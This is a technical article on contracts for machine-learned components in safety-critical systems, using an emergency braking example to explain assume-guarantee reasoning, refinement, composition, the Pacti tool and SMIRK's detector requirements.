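# Contracts for AI components in safety-critical systems: requirements, acceptance criteria and interfaces

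## Components, contracts and what changes when a component is learned

A component contract states what one part of a system may assume about its inputs and surroundings, and what its output will be like if those assumptions hold. Software engineers began to write such contracts in the 1980s. Engineers of cars, aircraft and other machines later adopted the idea because many teams and suppliers build the parts of one machine, and somebody has to fit them together. Engineers now also want contracts for machine-learned parts, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than a written design.

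### An emergency braking system

Automatic emergency braking slows or stops a car when a collision is imminent. A simple version has three parts. A camera component, a neural network, estimates the distance to the obstacle ahead. A controller uses this estimate and the car's speed to determine when to brake. The brakes then act on the controller's command.

Each part is a *component*, or module, with defined inputs and outputs, which engineers can develop and replace separately. A component's *interface* is the list of those inputs and outputs. The camera component, for example, takes an image and outputs a distance in metres. An interface specifies the form of the data but not its quality, so a camera component that output "40 metres" for every image would still satisfy its interface. A *contract* addresses quality through an *assumption*, which is what must hold of the component's inputs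 and surroundings, and a *guarantee*, which is what the supplier promises about the component whenever the assumption holds.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera component | Daylight, clear air, clean lens | The estimated distance is within a stated error of the true distance |
| Controller | A distance estimate and a correct speed reading arrive continually | If the estimate is below the danger distance for the current speed, the controller commands full braking |
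| Brakes | Dry road, brakes in good repair | On a command for full braking, the car loses speed at a stated rate or faster |

If all three contracts hold, the estimate is roughly right, so the controller brakes in time and the car slows without hitting the obstacle. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for verifying systems with learned parts, divides a braking system in the same way and gives its parts guarantees of this kind. Its example also has two conventional sensors, which show how much a guarantee depends on its assumption. The maker of the laser sensor guarantees its accuracy only in air free of rain and snow, and the maker of the radar only if the car in front has at least a certain width. Outside those conditions both sensors may well still work, but no one guarantees it, and the car manufacturer has to show by other means that the system is safe.

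An emergency braking system is *safety-critical*, meaning that its failure can injure or kill. A *hazard* is a system behaviour or state that can lead to such harm. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstrator that uses a learned camera component to brake for pedestrians in a simulator, and identifies two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake hard for nothing ("ghost braking"), which the driver has no chance to counteract. A detector tuned to miss fewer pedestrians will usually cause more ghost braking, so a contract that covered only one hazard could be met by making the other more likely. Truck drivers have also reported ghost braking to US regulators, including false activations set off by the shadow of an overpass, according to the trucking magazine Land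 Line in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Borg and colleagues kept theirs deliberately small: single-lane asphalt roads in open country, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Cars on sale must work in a much wider range of conditions. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline for its emergency braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031, citing tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light.

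A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Even for the small domain of the pedestrian demonstrator, the safety case for the learned component rests on 34 documents, data sets and test results. Contracts divide a safety case into parts, so that engineers can argue for the safety of the camera component separately from that of the brakes, but they do not replace it.

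### From software routines to physical systems

The term comes from Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel and called his method *design by contract*. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) illustrates it with a courier service in Paris. The customer hands over a parcel that weighs no more than 5 kg and has no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours. The courier is not obliged to deliver a parcel that is too heavy, and the customer does not have to meet any conditions beyond those listed.

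In a program, the code that calls a routine is the customer, and the routine is the courier. A *precondition* states what must be true when the call begins, and a *postcondition* states what will be true when the routine finishes. Meyer added the *class invariant*, a property that every object of a class has when it is created and still has after each call from outside. In a tree data structure, for example, the parent of a node's child must be that node. Much of this comes from work by Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra on proving programs correct, which places a precondition before a command and a postcondition after it.

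Under this scheme, a call that breaks the precondition is the caller's bug, and a result that breaks the postcondition is the routine's. Meyer therefore opposed "defensive programming", the habit of checking every condition on both sides, because the extra checks add code and therefore errors. The scheme also determines which replacements are allowed. A subcontractor may ask less of the customer than the original contractor did, or deliver more, but may not ask more or deliver less. Later theory called this rule *refinement*: one contract can replace another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much whenever the other's assumptions hold.

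Meyer's contracts concern a single call that begins and ends. A braking system runs continuously, because images keep arriving, and its components all run at once. For concurrent programs, researchers added conditions limiting how far other programs may interfere while one is running. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* grew out of this and related work. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) give its simplest rule in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. If a component has the desired property whenever some assumption holds, and the rest of the system makes that assumption hold, then the whole system has the property. This lets one verify the system without analysing all of it at once. In the braking example, the controller and the brakes stop the car in time provided that the distance estimates are accurate. If the camera component delivers accurate estimates,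 the car stops in time.

The example slightly overstates how well the rule applies, because braking also changes the camera's next images, making the dependence circular. Păsăreanu and colleagues point to more complex rules for circular dependencies, which require reasoning step by step through time.

Work on contracts for physical systems grew quickly in the 2000s. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), working in the European research project SPEEDS, proposed a model in which a component carries a set of contracts, so that engineers can treat its function and its other qualities together. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, Damm and Passerone (2012), in *Taming Dr. Frankenstein*, distinguished horizontal contracts, which govern how neighbouring parts fit together, from vertical contracts, which govern whether a detailed design is faithful to the more abstract one above it.

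In Meyer's scheme for software, someone is responsible for meeting every assumption. Contracts for machines can also include assumptions that no one is responsible for meeting, such as that the road is dry. If it rains, that assumption fails without a bug in the caller. The engineers must either show that the system will not operate in rain or make it detect rain and respond.

### What contracts are meant to buy

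*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) lists three benefits expected from dividing a program into modules: separate groups could work with little communication, one module could change drastically without changes to the others, and a reader could study the system one module at a time. Contracts in safety-critical systems were later expected to bring the corresponding benefits of separate development, local replacement and separate verification.

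Separate development matters most where a manufacturer buys parts from suppliers. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) reproduce a 2008 market survey of the car industry, in which 63% of tasks in system integration, test and verification ran late, against 44% for developing and testing application software and middleware. They trace many failures between manufacturers and suppliers to incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, such as missing failure rates or unmentioned interference through a shared resource. A contract requires designers to write down the assumptions they always make about parts they do not build, so that the other side can object before the parts are tested together.

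Verifying components separately lets engineers choose a method for each one. In the braking example of Vin and colleagues, the controller's guarantee does not depend on the weather or the traffic, so a mathematical proof may cover it completely. A separate test can establish how fast the car slows under full braking. Most of the testing budget can then go to the perception system, which has to work in varying outside conditions. In two simulated case studies, a braking system and a drone, their method gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing.

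Engineers can replace one component without changing the others only if the others don't depend on its internal details. Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an alphabetical index. In the first, changing how the program stored lines of text in memory meant changing every module. In the second, only one module depended on how the lines were stored, so only that module had to change. Contracts limit the effect of a change on evidence in the same way. Changing one component invalidates whole-system tests, and engineers must repeat them. If each component has its own contract, they need only show that the new version still satisfies its contract, and the evidence for the other components remains valid.

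It is less certain how much industry has benefited from contracts. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* (Okumus, Ramic and Kugele, 2025) examined 288 publications and found wide academic interest but limited industrial adoption. More than a third of the publications propose solutions that had not yet been implemented or validated, and few report practical experience. The case for contracts therefore rests more on theory and small demonstrations than on finished products.

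### What changes when a component is learned

Suppose first that a programmer writes the controller, starting from a specification (brake fully below the danger distance) and writing code to implement it. A reviewer can compare the two, and if the code doesn't match the specification, the code is wrong.

The developers of the camera component instead collect images labelled with the true distances, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its estimates come close to those distances. The examples take the place of the specification, and no part of the finished network corresponds to the instruction "find the obstacle". Păsăreanu and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers had no agreed formal definition of correctness for such components. The table above can still give the camera component a guarantee in the form of a bound on its error, but the developers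 did not build the network from that bound, and inspecting the network will not show whether its error stays within the bound.

The requirements for Borg and colleagues' pedestrian demonstrator allow the learned component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Under Meyer's rules, a single broken postcondition proves that the supplier has a bug. Here, one missed pedestrian does not prove a bug, because the contract guarantees a maximum miss rate rather than a correct result each time. Showing a breach requires counting misses over many cases.

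A rate depends on the cases it is measured on. A camera component that meets its 7% on sunny country roads may do far worse at dusk in a city, even though its code has not changed. The guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the *distribution* of the inputs, meaning which situations occur and how often. This assumption is hard to check because no simple measurement shows whether an image resembles the training data. Borg and colleagues require their component to reject unfamiliar input, and they added a second neural network that flags anomalies, so the component that helps to check the assumption is also learned. Even an image that looks ordinary to a person can cause an error. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that noise too faint for the human eye can change a network's answer, for instance from a red traffic light to a green one.

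Learned components also change often, because developers retrain them as they gather new data. Local replacement is therefore more valuable for them than for almost any other component, but it is also harder to justify, because retraining can change the network's behaviour on inputs where developers did not intend a change.

The braking example in *ScenicProver* gives the learned camera no guarantee. Its designers believe the camera will work well in practice, and they take the median of the camera, radar and laser estimates. When the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate too, whatever the camera outputs. In other conditions, such as snow, the designers have to test.

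Research on contracts for learned components is young. Okumus and colleagues examined 288 publications, collected in July 2023, and found only two that proposed such contracts, the earlier from 2020. More have followed, and several define a contract more loosely. In *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating how well learned components perform in different situations, a guarantee expresses a belief about safety in the current situation, supported by a safety case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats contracts for learned components as records of what developers assume and intend, often in probabilistic terms, rather than as formal guarantees in themselves. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists machine-checkable contracts, including those for learned components, as a research direction.

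Meyer's courier must deliver within four hours or be in breach of contract. The camera component's contract is looser, because it specifies an error rate, measured on a sample of situations and valid for similar ones. It is an open question whether such a contract can still allow one team to build the component, another to verify it and a third to replace it without anyone re-examining the whole braking system.

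## When a component satisfies a contract, and how contracts combine

When separate teams build the camera component, the controller and the brakes, they need exact rules for when a part meets its contract and what the parts' contracts imply about the whole car. The theory of contracts provides these rules, which apply equally to learned and programmed components.

### Satisfying a contract

The theory represents a component as the set of *behaviours* it allows. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) defines a behaviour as a signal that gives every variable in the system a value at every moment of a run. For the braking car, a behaviour includes the true distance to the obstacle, the estimated distance, the speed, the brake command and the weather. The camera component restricts only how the estimate relates to the scene in front of the car. When two components run together, the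 only possible behaviours are those that both allow.

A contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are statements that are true of some behaviours and false of others. A component satisfies the contract if "A implies G" is true of all its behaviours. Any behaviour for which A is true and G is false is a breach.

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. If the camera's contract assumes clear air, the component satisfies the contract in fog whatever it outputs, just as Meyer's courier commits no breach by refusing a parcel that is too heavy. This limits the supplier's responsibility, as it should, but it also makes some contracts worthless. If a contract assumes conditions that never occur, a component that outputs "40 metres" for every image satisfies it. Anyone told that a component satisfies its contract therefore needs to check how much the contract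 assumes.

The lecture slides *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) give two checks against empty contracts. A contract is *consistent* if at least one component can satisfy it, and *compatible* if at least one environment can meet its assumption. The slides also forbid a component to constrain its environment. Without that rule, a camera component could satisfy any guarantee about obstacles by ruling out every behaviour in which an obstacle appears, which no real camera can do.

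Two different contracts can accept the same components, because a component has to meet the guarantee G only when the assumption A holds. Theorists remove this ambiguity by replacing G with "A implies G", which gives a *saturated* contract. The formulas below are for saturated contracts.

### Refinement

Suppose the car manufacturer requires a distance error of at most 2 m for obstacles up to 80 m away, in wet or dry weather. Two suppliers each offer a camera component with its own contract.

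| Contract | Largest error | Range | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the manufacturer | 2 m | 80 m | Wet or dry |
| All-weather component | 1.5 m | 100 m | Wet or dry |
| Dry-weather component | 0.5 m | 80 m | Dry only |

An offered contract C₁ is good enough if it refines the required contract C₂, which takes two conditions:

- A₂ implies A₁. Wherever the required contract applies, the offered one applies too.
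- "A₁ implies G₁" implies "A₂ implies G₂". Any component that satisfies the offered contract also satisfies the required one.

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pacti* that, once the first condition holds, checking the second only requires showing that G₁ implies G₂ in the situations that A₂ covers.

The all-weather component passes because an obstacle within 80 m is also within 100 m, and an error of at most 1.5 m is also at most 2 m. The dry-weather component fails the first condition because the required contract covers rain and the supplier has promised nothing about rain.

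The two offers cannot replace each other either, because the dry-weather contract does not cover rain and the all-weather contract does not guarantee an error of at most 0.5 m on dry days. Refinement is a partial order, so it can't rank every component from worst to best. Engineers can apply the same two conditions to a new version of a component.

### Composition

*Composition* turns the contracts of connected components into one contract for the assembly. For two contracts, Benveniste and colleagues give it this form:

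- Guarantee: G₁ and G₂
- Assumption: (A₁ and A₂), or not (G₁ and G₂)

The combined guarantee is G₁ and G₂, because both components run at once and each keeps its own guarantee. Using "A₁ and A₂" as the combined assumption would be too strict, because the components help meet each other's assumptions. For example, the controller assumes that distance estimates arrive continually, and the camera component supplies them, so nothing outside the car has to. Benveniste and colleagues therefore use the formula, which gives the least restrictive condition A such that A and G₂ together ensure A₁, and A and G₁ together ensure A₂.

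Its last clause, "or not (G₁ and G₂)", adds the behaviours in which at least one component breaks its guarantee. This is safe because components that satisfy their contracts never produce them. The clause removes from the assumption whatever the components already guarantee to each other. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the same formula for any number of components. The resulting contract is the strongest that the assembly is sure to satisfy if each component satisfies its own.

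For example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle on a dry road, and the manufacturer wants to know when the controller must brake.

| What uses up distance | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 15² ÷ (2 × 6) | 18.75 m |
| Total delay of 0.3 s | 15 × 0.3 | 4.5 m |
| Error in the distance estimate | | 2 m |
| Total | | 25.25 m |

The total delay includes the wait for the next image, the computing time and the time the brakes take to act. The controller's contract must therefore require full braking as soon as the estimate falls to 25.25 m. In the worst case the camera component overestimates the distance by 2 m, so the obstacle is really 23.25 m away. The car travels 4.5 m before the brakes act and 18.75 m while braking, so it stops just as it reaches the obstacle. A real design would therefore add a margin. If the camera component underestimates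 the distance by 2 m, the car stops 4 m short of the obstacle.

The composed contract no longer assumes that estimates arrive, because the camera component guarantees them. It still assumes a dry road, brakes in good repair and a correct speed reading, which none of the three components guarantees. An all-weather camera component would not extend the composed contract to rain as long as the brakes' contract assumes a dry road. If the brake supplier also guaranteed a deceleration of 4 m/s² on wet roads, the braking distance on those roads would grow to 28.1 m, and the controller would have to brake at an estimated distance of 34.6 m.

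The composed contract guarantees accurate estimates, prompt commands and hard braking, but these alone do not imply that the car stops in time. To show that it avoids a collision, the engineers also need the physics formula for braking distance and two premises about the obstacle, namely that it stands still and that it comes into view at least 23.25 m away. With these, they can show that the composed contract refines the contract for the whole car.

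### Several requirements on one part, and a part that is missing

*Conjunction* combines several requirements on a single component. The manufacturer might want the accuracy of both offers, with an error of at most 1.5 m for obstacles up to 100 m away in any weather, and at most 0.5 m for obstacles up to 80 m away on dry days. Each guarantee then applies whenever its own assumption holds. For an obstacle 50 m away, the component must be accurate to 0.5 m on a dry day and to 1.5 m in rain.

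*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) describes another way to combine requirements, called *merging*. The merged contract makes the assumptions of both original contracts and gives the guarantees of both. Merging would suit the two accuracy requirements poorly, because the merged contract would cover only dry days. It suits requirements from different teams, for instance when one team specifies what a circuit computes and another specifies its timing.

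Conjunction works badly when two requirements concern different variables, because Benveniste and colleagues warn that it can end up treating every environment as legal. Suppose one requirement on a camera assumes a steady 12-volt supply and the other assumes a temperature below 50 °C. The conjunction's assumption holds whenever either of these does. It therefore holds for a camera that has a steady 12-volt supply but is hotter than 50 °C, although only the first requirement's guarantee applies there.

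The *quotient* gives the contract for a missing part. The manufacturer has a contract (A, G) for the whole system and already owns a part with contract (A₁, G₁). The quotient is the least demanding contract whose composition with the existing part's contract refines the system's:

- Assumption: A and G₁
- Guarantee: (G and A₁), or not (A and G₁)

The missing part can rely on the system's assumption and the existing part's guarantee. It must deliver the system's guarantee and whatever the existing part assumes. In 2015, Benveniste and colleagues still listed the quotient as nonexistent for these contracts. Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues published the general formula in 2018 in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. They wanted the least demanding contract because it leaves whoever builds the part the most freedom.

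In the braking example, suppose the controller already exists and brakes at an estimated distance of 30 m when the car travels at 15 m/s. The car needs 23.25 m to react and stop, so the missing camera component may overestimate the distance by up to 6.75 m. Underestimates need no limit to avoid this collision, because braking too early does not cause it. To prevent ghost braking, the manufacturer must add a separate requirement to the system's contract.

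### What the tool Pacti computes

Each of these operations produces a longer formula than the ones it is applied to, so engineers need software to apply them repeatedly. Pacti, an open-source Python package, computes compositions, quotients and mergers and checks refinement. A Pacti contract lists the component's inputs and outputs, its assumptions about the inputs, and guarantees that relate outputs to inputs.

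Incer and colleagues illustrate composition with two components in series. Each guarantees an output no larger than its input, but the first assumes an input of at most 2 and the second an input of at most 1. Pacti returns a contract for the pair that assumes an input of at most 1 and guarantees a final output no larger than that input. This contract doesn't mention the signal between the two components, so a designer can read the contract without knowing what is inside the pair.

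Because Pacti removes the internal signals, the composition it returns may be somewhat weaker than the exact one, and the quotient somewhat more demanding. Both changes are safe, because a system that satisfies the exact composition also satisfies the weaker contract, and a part that satisfies the more demanding quotient still completes the system. Unlike in the underlying theory, however, the order in which a designer combines components can affect the result.

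The same paper derives a contract for a learned object detector at a pedestrian crossing. The system contract sets a minimum probability of safe behaviour for each distance between 1 and 10 from the crossing, and the controller's contract states how that probability depends on the detector's hit rate, the share of pedestrians it recognises. From these contracts, Pacti computed that the detector needs a hit rate of about 96% at distance 1, about 70% at distance 5, and at least 60% at every distance. The contract's variables are rates over many cases, which fits the way developers test learned components. The controller's figures come from a probabilistic model that the researchers evaluated at a sample of hit rates, and they hold only within the range sampled.

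Pacti's first version handles only *linear inequalities*, in which a sum of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number, stays below or above a limit. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes the same restriction and adds that developers can extend the tool to other kinds of constraint. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) covers one of these other kinds, a restricted form of *temporal logic*, which is used to state what happens always, eventually or again and again.

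At a fixed 15 m/s, the stopping distance is a single number, so linear inequalities can handle the braking calculation. Over a range of speeds, they can't express it exactly, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Engineers must then approximate the curve with straight lines or prove that step by other means. Vin and colleagues took the second approach in their braking study. Pacti carried out many of the operations, but the last step, from the composed contract to "the car keeps its distance", involved products and rounding, for which no algorithm can settle every case. They wrote that proof by hand in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and the handwritten proofs took significant time. For their drone study, which was about as complex, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them too.

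Contracts are also difficult to combine when components form a feedback loop. Pacti rejects two components that feed each other if each one's assumptions depend on what the other supplies. *Contract composition for dynamical control systems* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2024) handles feedback by letting a component's assumption at one moment depend on its outputs up to the moment before. For example, an automated car can assume that a human driver will not change lanes while the two cars are side by side. The method checks whether the component contracts imply the system's contract, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of components.

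### Independent development and what it presupposes

A theorem justifies developing components independently. If every component satisfies its own contract, and the composition of those contracts refines the system's contract, then the assembled system satisfies the system's contract. This is because every behaviour of the assembly is a behaviour of each component, so all the components' guarantees hold in it. Together they form the guarantee of the composed contract, and by refinement the system's contract holds as well. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin used a computer to check the theory in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*.

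The theorem also applies at the supplier level. A supplier can replace a contract with one that refines it, or divide the work among subcontractors whose composed contracts refine it, without consulting the other suppliers. The manufacturer checks the refinement once, before anyone builds a component.

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta's *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* applies this reasoning to InterFuser, an existing learned driving system, on a simulated three-lane motorway with two other cars. It divides the system into an environment and a car, and the car into perception and control. The perception contract limits the error in the other cars' positions along the road to 2 m. The control contract requires braking whenever the estimated gap, less those 2 m, is no more than the braking distance plus 1 m. With the paper's assumed deceleration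 of 4.6 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s would have to brake when the estimated gap reaches 27.5 m, close to the figure worked out above.

The environment has contracts too. Under one of them, a car that brakes at a safe distance will still be at a safe distance a moment later. The researchers used software to check whether the contracts together ruled out a crash, and found a gap. Their model advanced in steps of one second, and within one step the car could pass from "safe, no need to brake" to "too close to stop". They added another environment contract that rules out such jumps. The proof then succeeded, and the refinement checks took only a few seconds.

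They then ran 288 simulations and checked every contract in each. The contract that ruled out sudden jumps failed in 146 of them, which the researchers put down to other cars cutting in dangerously. The proof was valid, but this contract was one of its premises, so it did not cover about half the runs.

The car crashed in 62 runs. In the dangerous moments just before the crash, the perception contract failed in 58 cases and the control contract in 52. Developers can use these counts to decide where to look for faults, but the counts don't show that the faults caused the crashes. By the study's measure, the car still had room to stop in only one of the 62 cases. The perception contract failed in 169 runs overall, most of which did not end in a crash.

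In three of the crashes, the car and all its parts had satisfied their contracts. The researchers traced these crashes to a mistake in their set-up. Another car had hit the test car while changing lanes and dragged it forward, and the simulator counted this as the test car hitting something in front of it, a case their model did not include.

A variable must also have the same meaning in every contract. In the researchers' model, each car was a point, but in the simulator it had a length and a width. A car whose centre is in the next lane can still have a corner in front of the test car, so the researchers had to redefine "car ahead" before they could check the contracts.

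Dependencies between components must not be purely circular. Suppose one component works correctly only if a second does, and the second only if the first does. Both contracts hold even if neither component ever works. The composition formula shows the problem, because the composed contract assumes that at least one of the two works, and nothing outside them can ensure that.

The theorem also requires each component to satisfy its contract in every behaviour. For a learned component, tests can usually support only the weaker claim that the contract holds with a certain probability.

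Finally, the model of the environment has to be correct. In the braking example, the obstacle stands still. Suppose instead that a car rolls towards the braking car at 5 m/s. The braking car needs 0.3 s to react and 2.5 s to stop, and in those 2.8 s the other car covers 14 m. The two collide, although the camera component, the controller and the brakes all satisfy their contracts.

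## What the contract of a learned component contains

So far, the camera component's contract covers only the maximum error, the range and the weather conditions. Two teams that agreed on only these could still build incompatible parts. They might measure distance from different points on the car, or disagree about whether someone lying on the road counts as a pedestrian.

SMIRK, a pedestrian braking demonstrator by Borg and colleagues, has public requirements detailed enough to fill in most of what is missing. Its developers followed AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from scoping the safety argument to installing the finished component.

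The table sketches a contract for a detector like SMIRK's. The image format, the label and the operating conditions follow SMIRK, and the other entries are illustrative.

| Field | Entry | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Images of 752 × 480 pixels, 10 per second, from a camera at a stated position | Camera supplier and manufacturer |
| Output | A box around each pedestrian, a position in metres from the front bumper, a confidence score | Detector supplier |
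| Timing | Each result carries the time of its image and is at most 0.1 s old | Detector supplier |
| Label | "Pedestrian" means a person in an upright pose | Manufacturer and detector supplier |
| Confidence | Of the detections scored near 0.8, between 75% and 85% are correct | Detector supplier |
| Operating conditions | Rural road, clear daylight, at most 70 km/h | Manufacturer |
| Data | All pedestrian types, angles and distances found in those conditions | Detector supplier, checked by an independent tester |
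| Performance and robustness | Limits on misses, false alarms and position error | Detector supplier |
| Failed assumption | The detector reports "no valid result" and the car warns the driver | Detector supplier for the report, manufacturer for the response |

### Formats, timing and labels

The contract needs to state the unit of each distance and the point it is measured from. A camera behind the windscreen sits perhaps 2 m behind the front bumper. If the detector measures from the camera but the controller assumes distances start at the bumper, every distance is 2 m too long, which uses up the whole error allowance in the braking calculation above.

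The choice of unit also affects how strict a limit is. An example requirement from Hawkins and colleagues allows a position error of 5 pixels, while SMIRK's limit is 50 cm. With SMIRK's camera, 5 pixels correspond to a sideways error of about 6 cm for a pedestrian 10 m away and about 45 cm for one 80 m away.

SMIRK requires the detector to process at least 10 images per second, but this doesn't limit how old each result can be. If images wait in a queue for 0.3 s, the detector can still deliver 10 results per second, but at 70 km/h the car has moved nearly 6 m by the time each result arrives. A contract therefore also needs to set a maximum age for results, and each result must include the time when the camera took the image, not the time when the network finished processing it.

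The contract has to define its labels precisely enough to measure against. SMIRK's detector has to recognise people in upright poses, so a person sitting or lying on the road falls outside its contract. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a pedestrian is not a point, so a 50 cm limit on position is ambiguous until the contract says which part of the body to measure. They suggest the part closest to the roadway. If someone's arm is outstretched, the hand and chest could be 50 cm apart.

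The contract must also define "detected". Borg and colleagues compare the detector's box with the true box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a correct detection, and anything lower counts as a false positive. Two boxes of equal size score 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. At 80 m, a person half a metre wide fills about six pixels of SMIRK's image, so a two-pixel error can turn a correct detection into a false positive.

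In many of SMIRK's false positives, the detector had found a distant child but drawn the box badly, and braking would have been right. The team therefore reserved "ghost braking" for the car's behaviour and "false positive" for the detector's. Borg and colleagues report that newcomers found these definitions hard to grasp and that the project spent substantial time agreeing on what they meant. This was one project, but its members all worked in automotive research and development. Suppliers who never meet would have less chance to notice such a misunderstanding.

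### Confidence scores and calibration

Most detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each detection. The scores are *calibrated* if, among all detections with a given score, the share that is correct equals the score. For example, if a calibrated detector reports 1,000 pedestrians with a score of 0.8 each, about 800 of those detections should be correct.

| Score | Detections | Correct if calibrated | Actually correct |
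|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 540 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 30 |

The score of 0.9 is calibrated, but detections scored 0.7 are correct only 60% of the time and those scored 0.5 only 30%, so the detector is overconfident at the lower scores. If a controller brakes for every score of 0.7 or more, the scores imply 150 false alarms, but there would be 180. The average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections at each score, is 5 percentage points. This average is called the *expected calibration error*. In a contract, a limit on the gap in each score range is safer than a limit on the average, because a large gap in a rare score range would barely affect the average.

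Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. In the example, 750 of the 1,000 detections are correct, so a detector that scored them all 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, but the controller could not use the scores to separate correct detections from incorrect ones. Calibration also does not cover missed pedestrians, because a pedestrian without a box has no score. Like an error rate, calibration holds only for the mix of situations in which it was measured.

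None of SMIRK's six performance requirements mentions calibration. The team used the score only to decide when the detector reports a pedestrian, which it does if the score exceeds 0.448. They chose this cut-off because it kept false alarms on the development data within the required limit. A score of 0.448 does not mean that the detection has a 44.8% chance of being right. If the developers retrain the network, they have to choose the cut-off again because the scores may shift.

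### Operating conditions and data

The operational design domain supplies most of the contract's assumptions. For a learned component it also determines which data the developers need. Under AMLAS, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In SMIRK's case this means, among other things:

- Relevant: images show a road from the viewpoint of the car's own camera.
- Complete: pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 m, from every angle and at speeds up to 15 km/h.
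- Accurate: each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would.
- Balanced: the data represent both sexes and different ages.

These requirements are adapted from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). Several of the originals specified a "sufficient range" of examples, which nobody can test, so Borg and colleagues replaced "sufficient" with more specific words.

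Gauerhof and colleagues also checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against their requirements for a car on British roads in daylight, and it failed many of them. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and included no British pelican crossings, no fog, no running pedestrians and nobody with an umbrella. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than the 50 m at which the car had to recognise them. A detector trained on JAAD had an average miss rate of about 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall, but 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall, who are generally further away. Without written data requirements, a team could have trained on these videos and seen only the overall miss rate.

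Balancing a dataset requires deciding which population it should resemble. Adult men make up 39% of the Swedish population but 57% of the pedestrians killed in collisions with vehicles. The SMIRK team aimed for the mix in fatal accidents rather than in the general population, then raised the share of women to reduce a possible bias, which left men at 50%.

Labels also depend on human judgement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists decided the labels by discussion rather than by majority vote. A contract that sets an error limit should therefore also state how people produced the labels used to count errors.

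SMIRK's data come from a simulator, which makes the labels exact but means that a script must add every object that is not a pedestrian. A camera on a real road records thousands of such objects without anyone planning it, whereas SMIRK's scripts added only simple shapes such as cones and cylinders. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify these negative examples for simulated data.

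### From a hazard to a number

Gauerhof and colleagues trace a requirement from the vehicle down to the detector. The hazard is that a self-driving car fails to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. The car must therefore stop whenever a pedestrian is crossing, and it must detect the pedestrian early enough to stop comfortably. So when the car is 50 m from the crossing, the detector is required to identify everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it.

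The 50 m figure is based on a car travelling at 60 km/h that loses about 20 km/h per second on a damp road. But at that rate the car stops in 3 seconds and covers only 25 m, because it slows throughout. It would cover 50 m in 3 seconds if it did not brake at all. The extra 25 m adds safety because it leaves the car 1.5 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and react, but the study does not present it as an allowance for that.

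Two further limits define "identify" more precisely. The detector may miss a pedestrian in at most 1 of 5 images. A miss is allowed because the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every image, and the next component ignores a change that lasts for only one image. The position must be correct to within 50 cm, which the researchers judged a sufficient safety margin but did not support with a calculation.

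The SMIRK team adapted these limits and added others. SMIRK's limits apply to objects that, according to the radar, the car will hit in less than 4 seconds. The team took the 4-second threshold from an existing design and checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's top speed, a car covers 78 m in that time, which is consistent with the 80 m in most of the limits.

| Requirement | Limit | Reason given |
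|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | An example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in a feasibility study and system tests |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | Inspired by earlier research |
| False positives within 80 m | At most 1 per 1,000 images | Inspired by earlier research |
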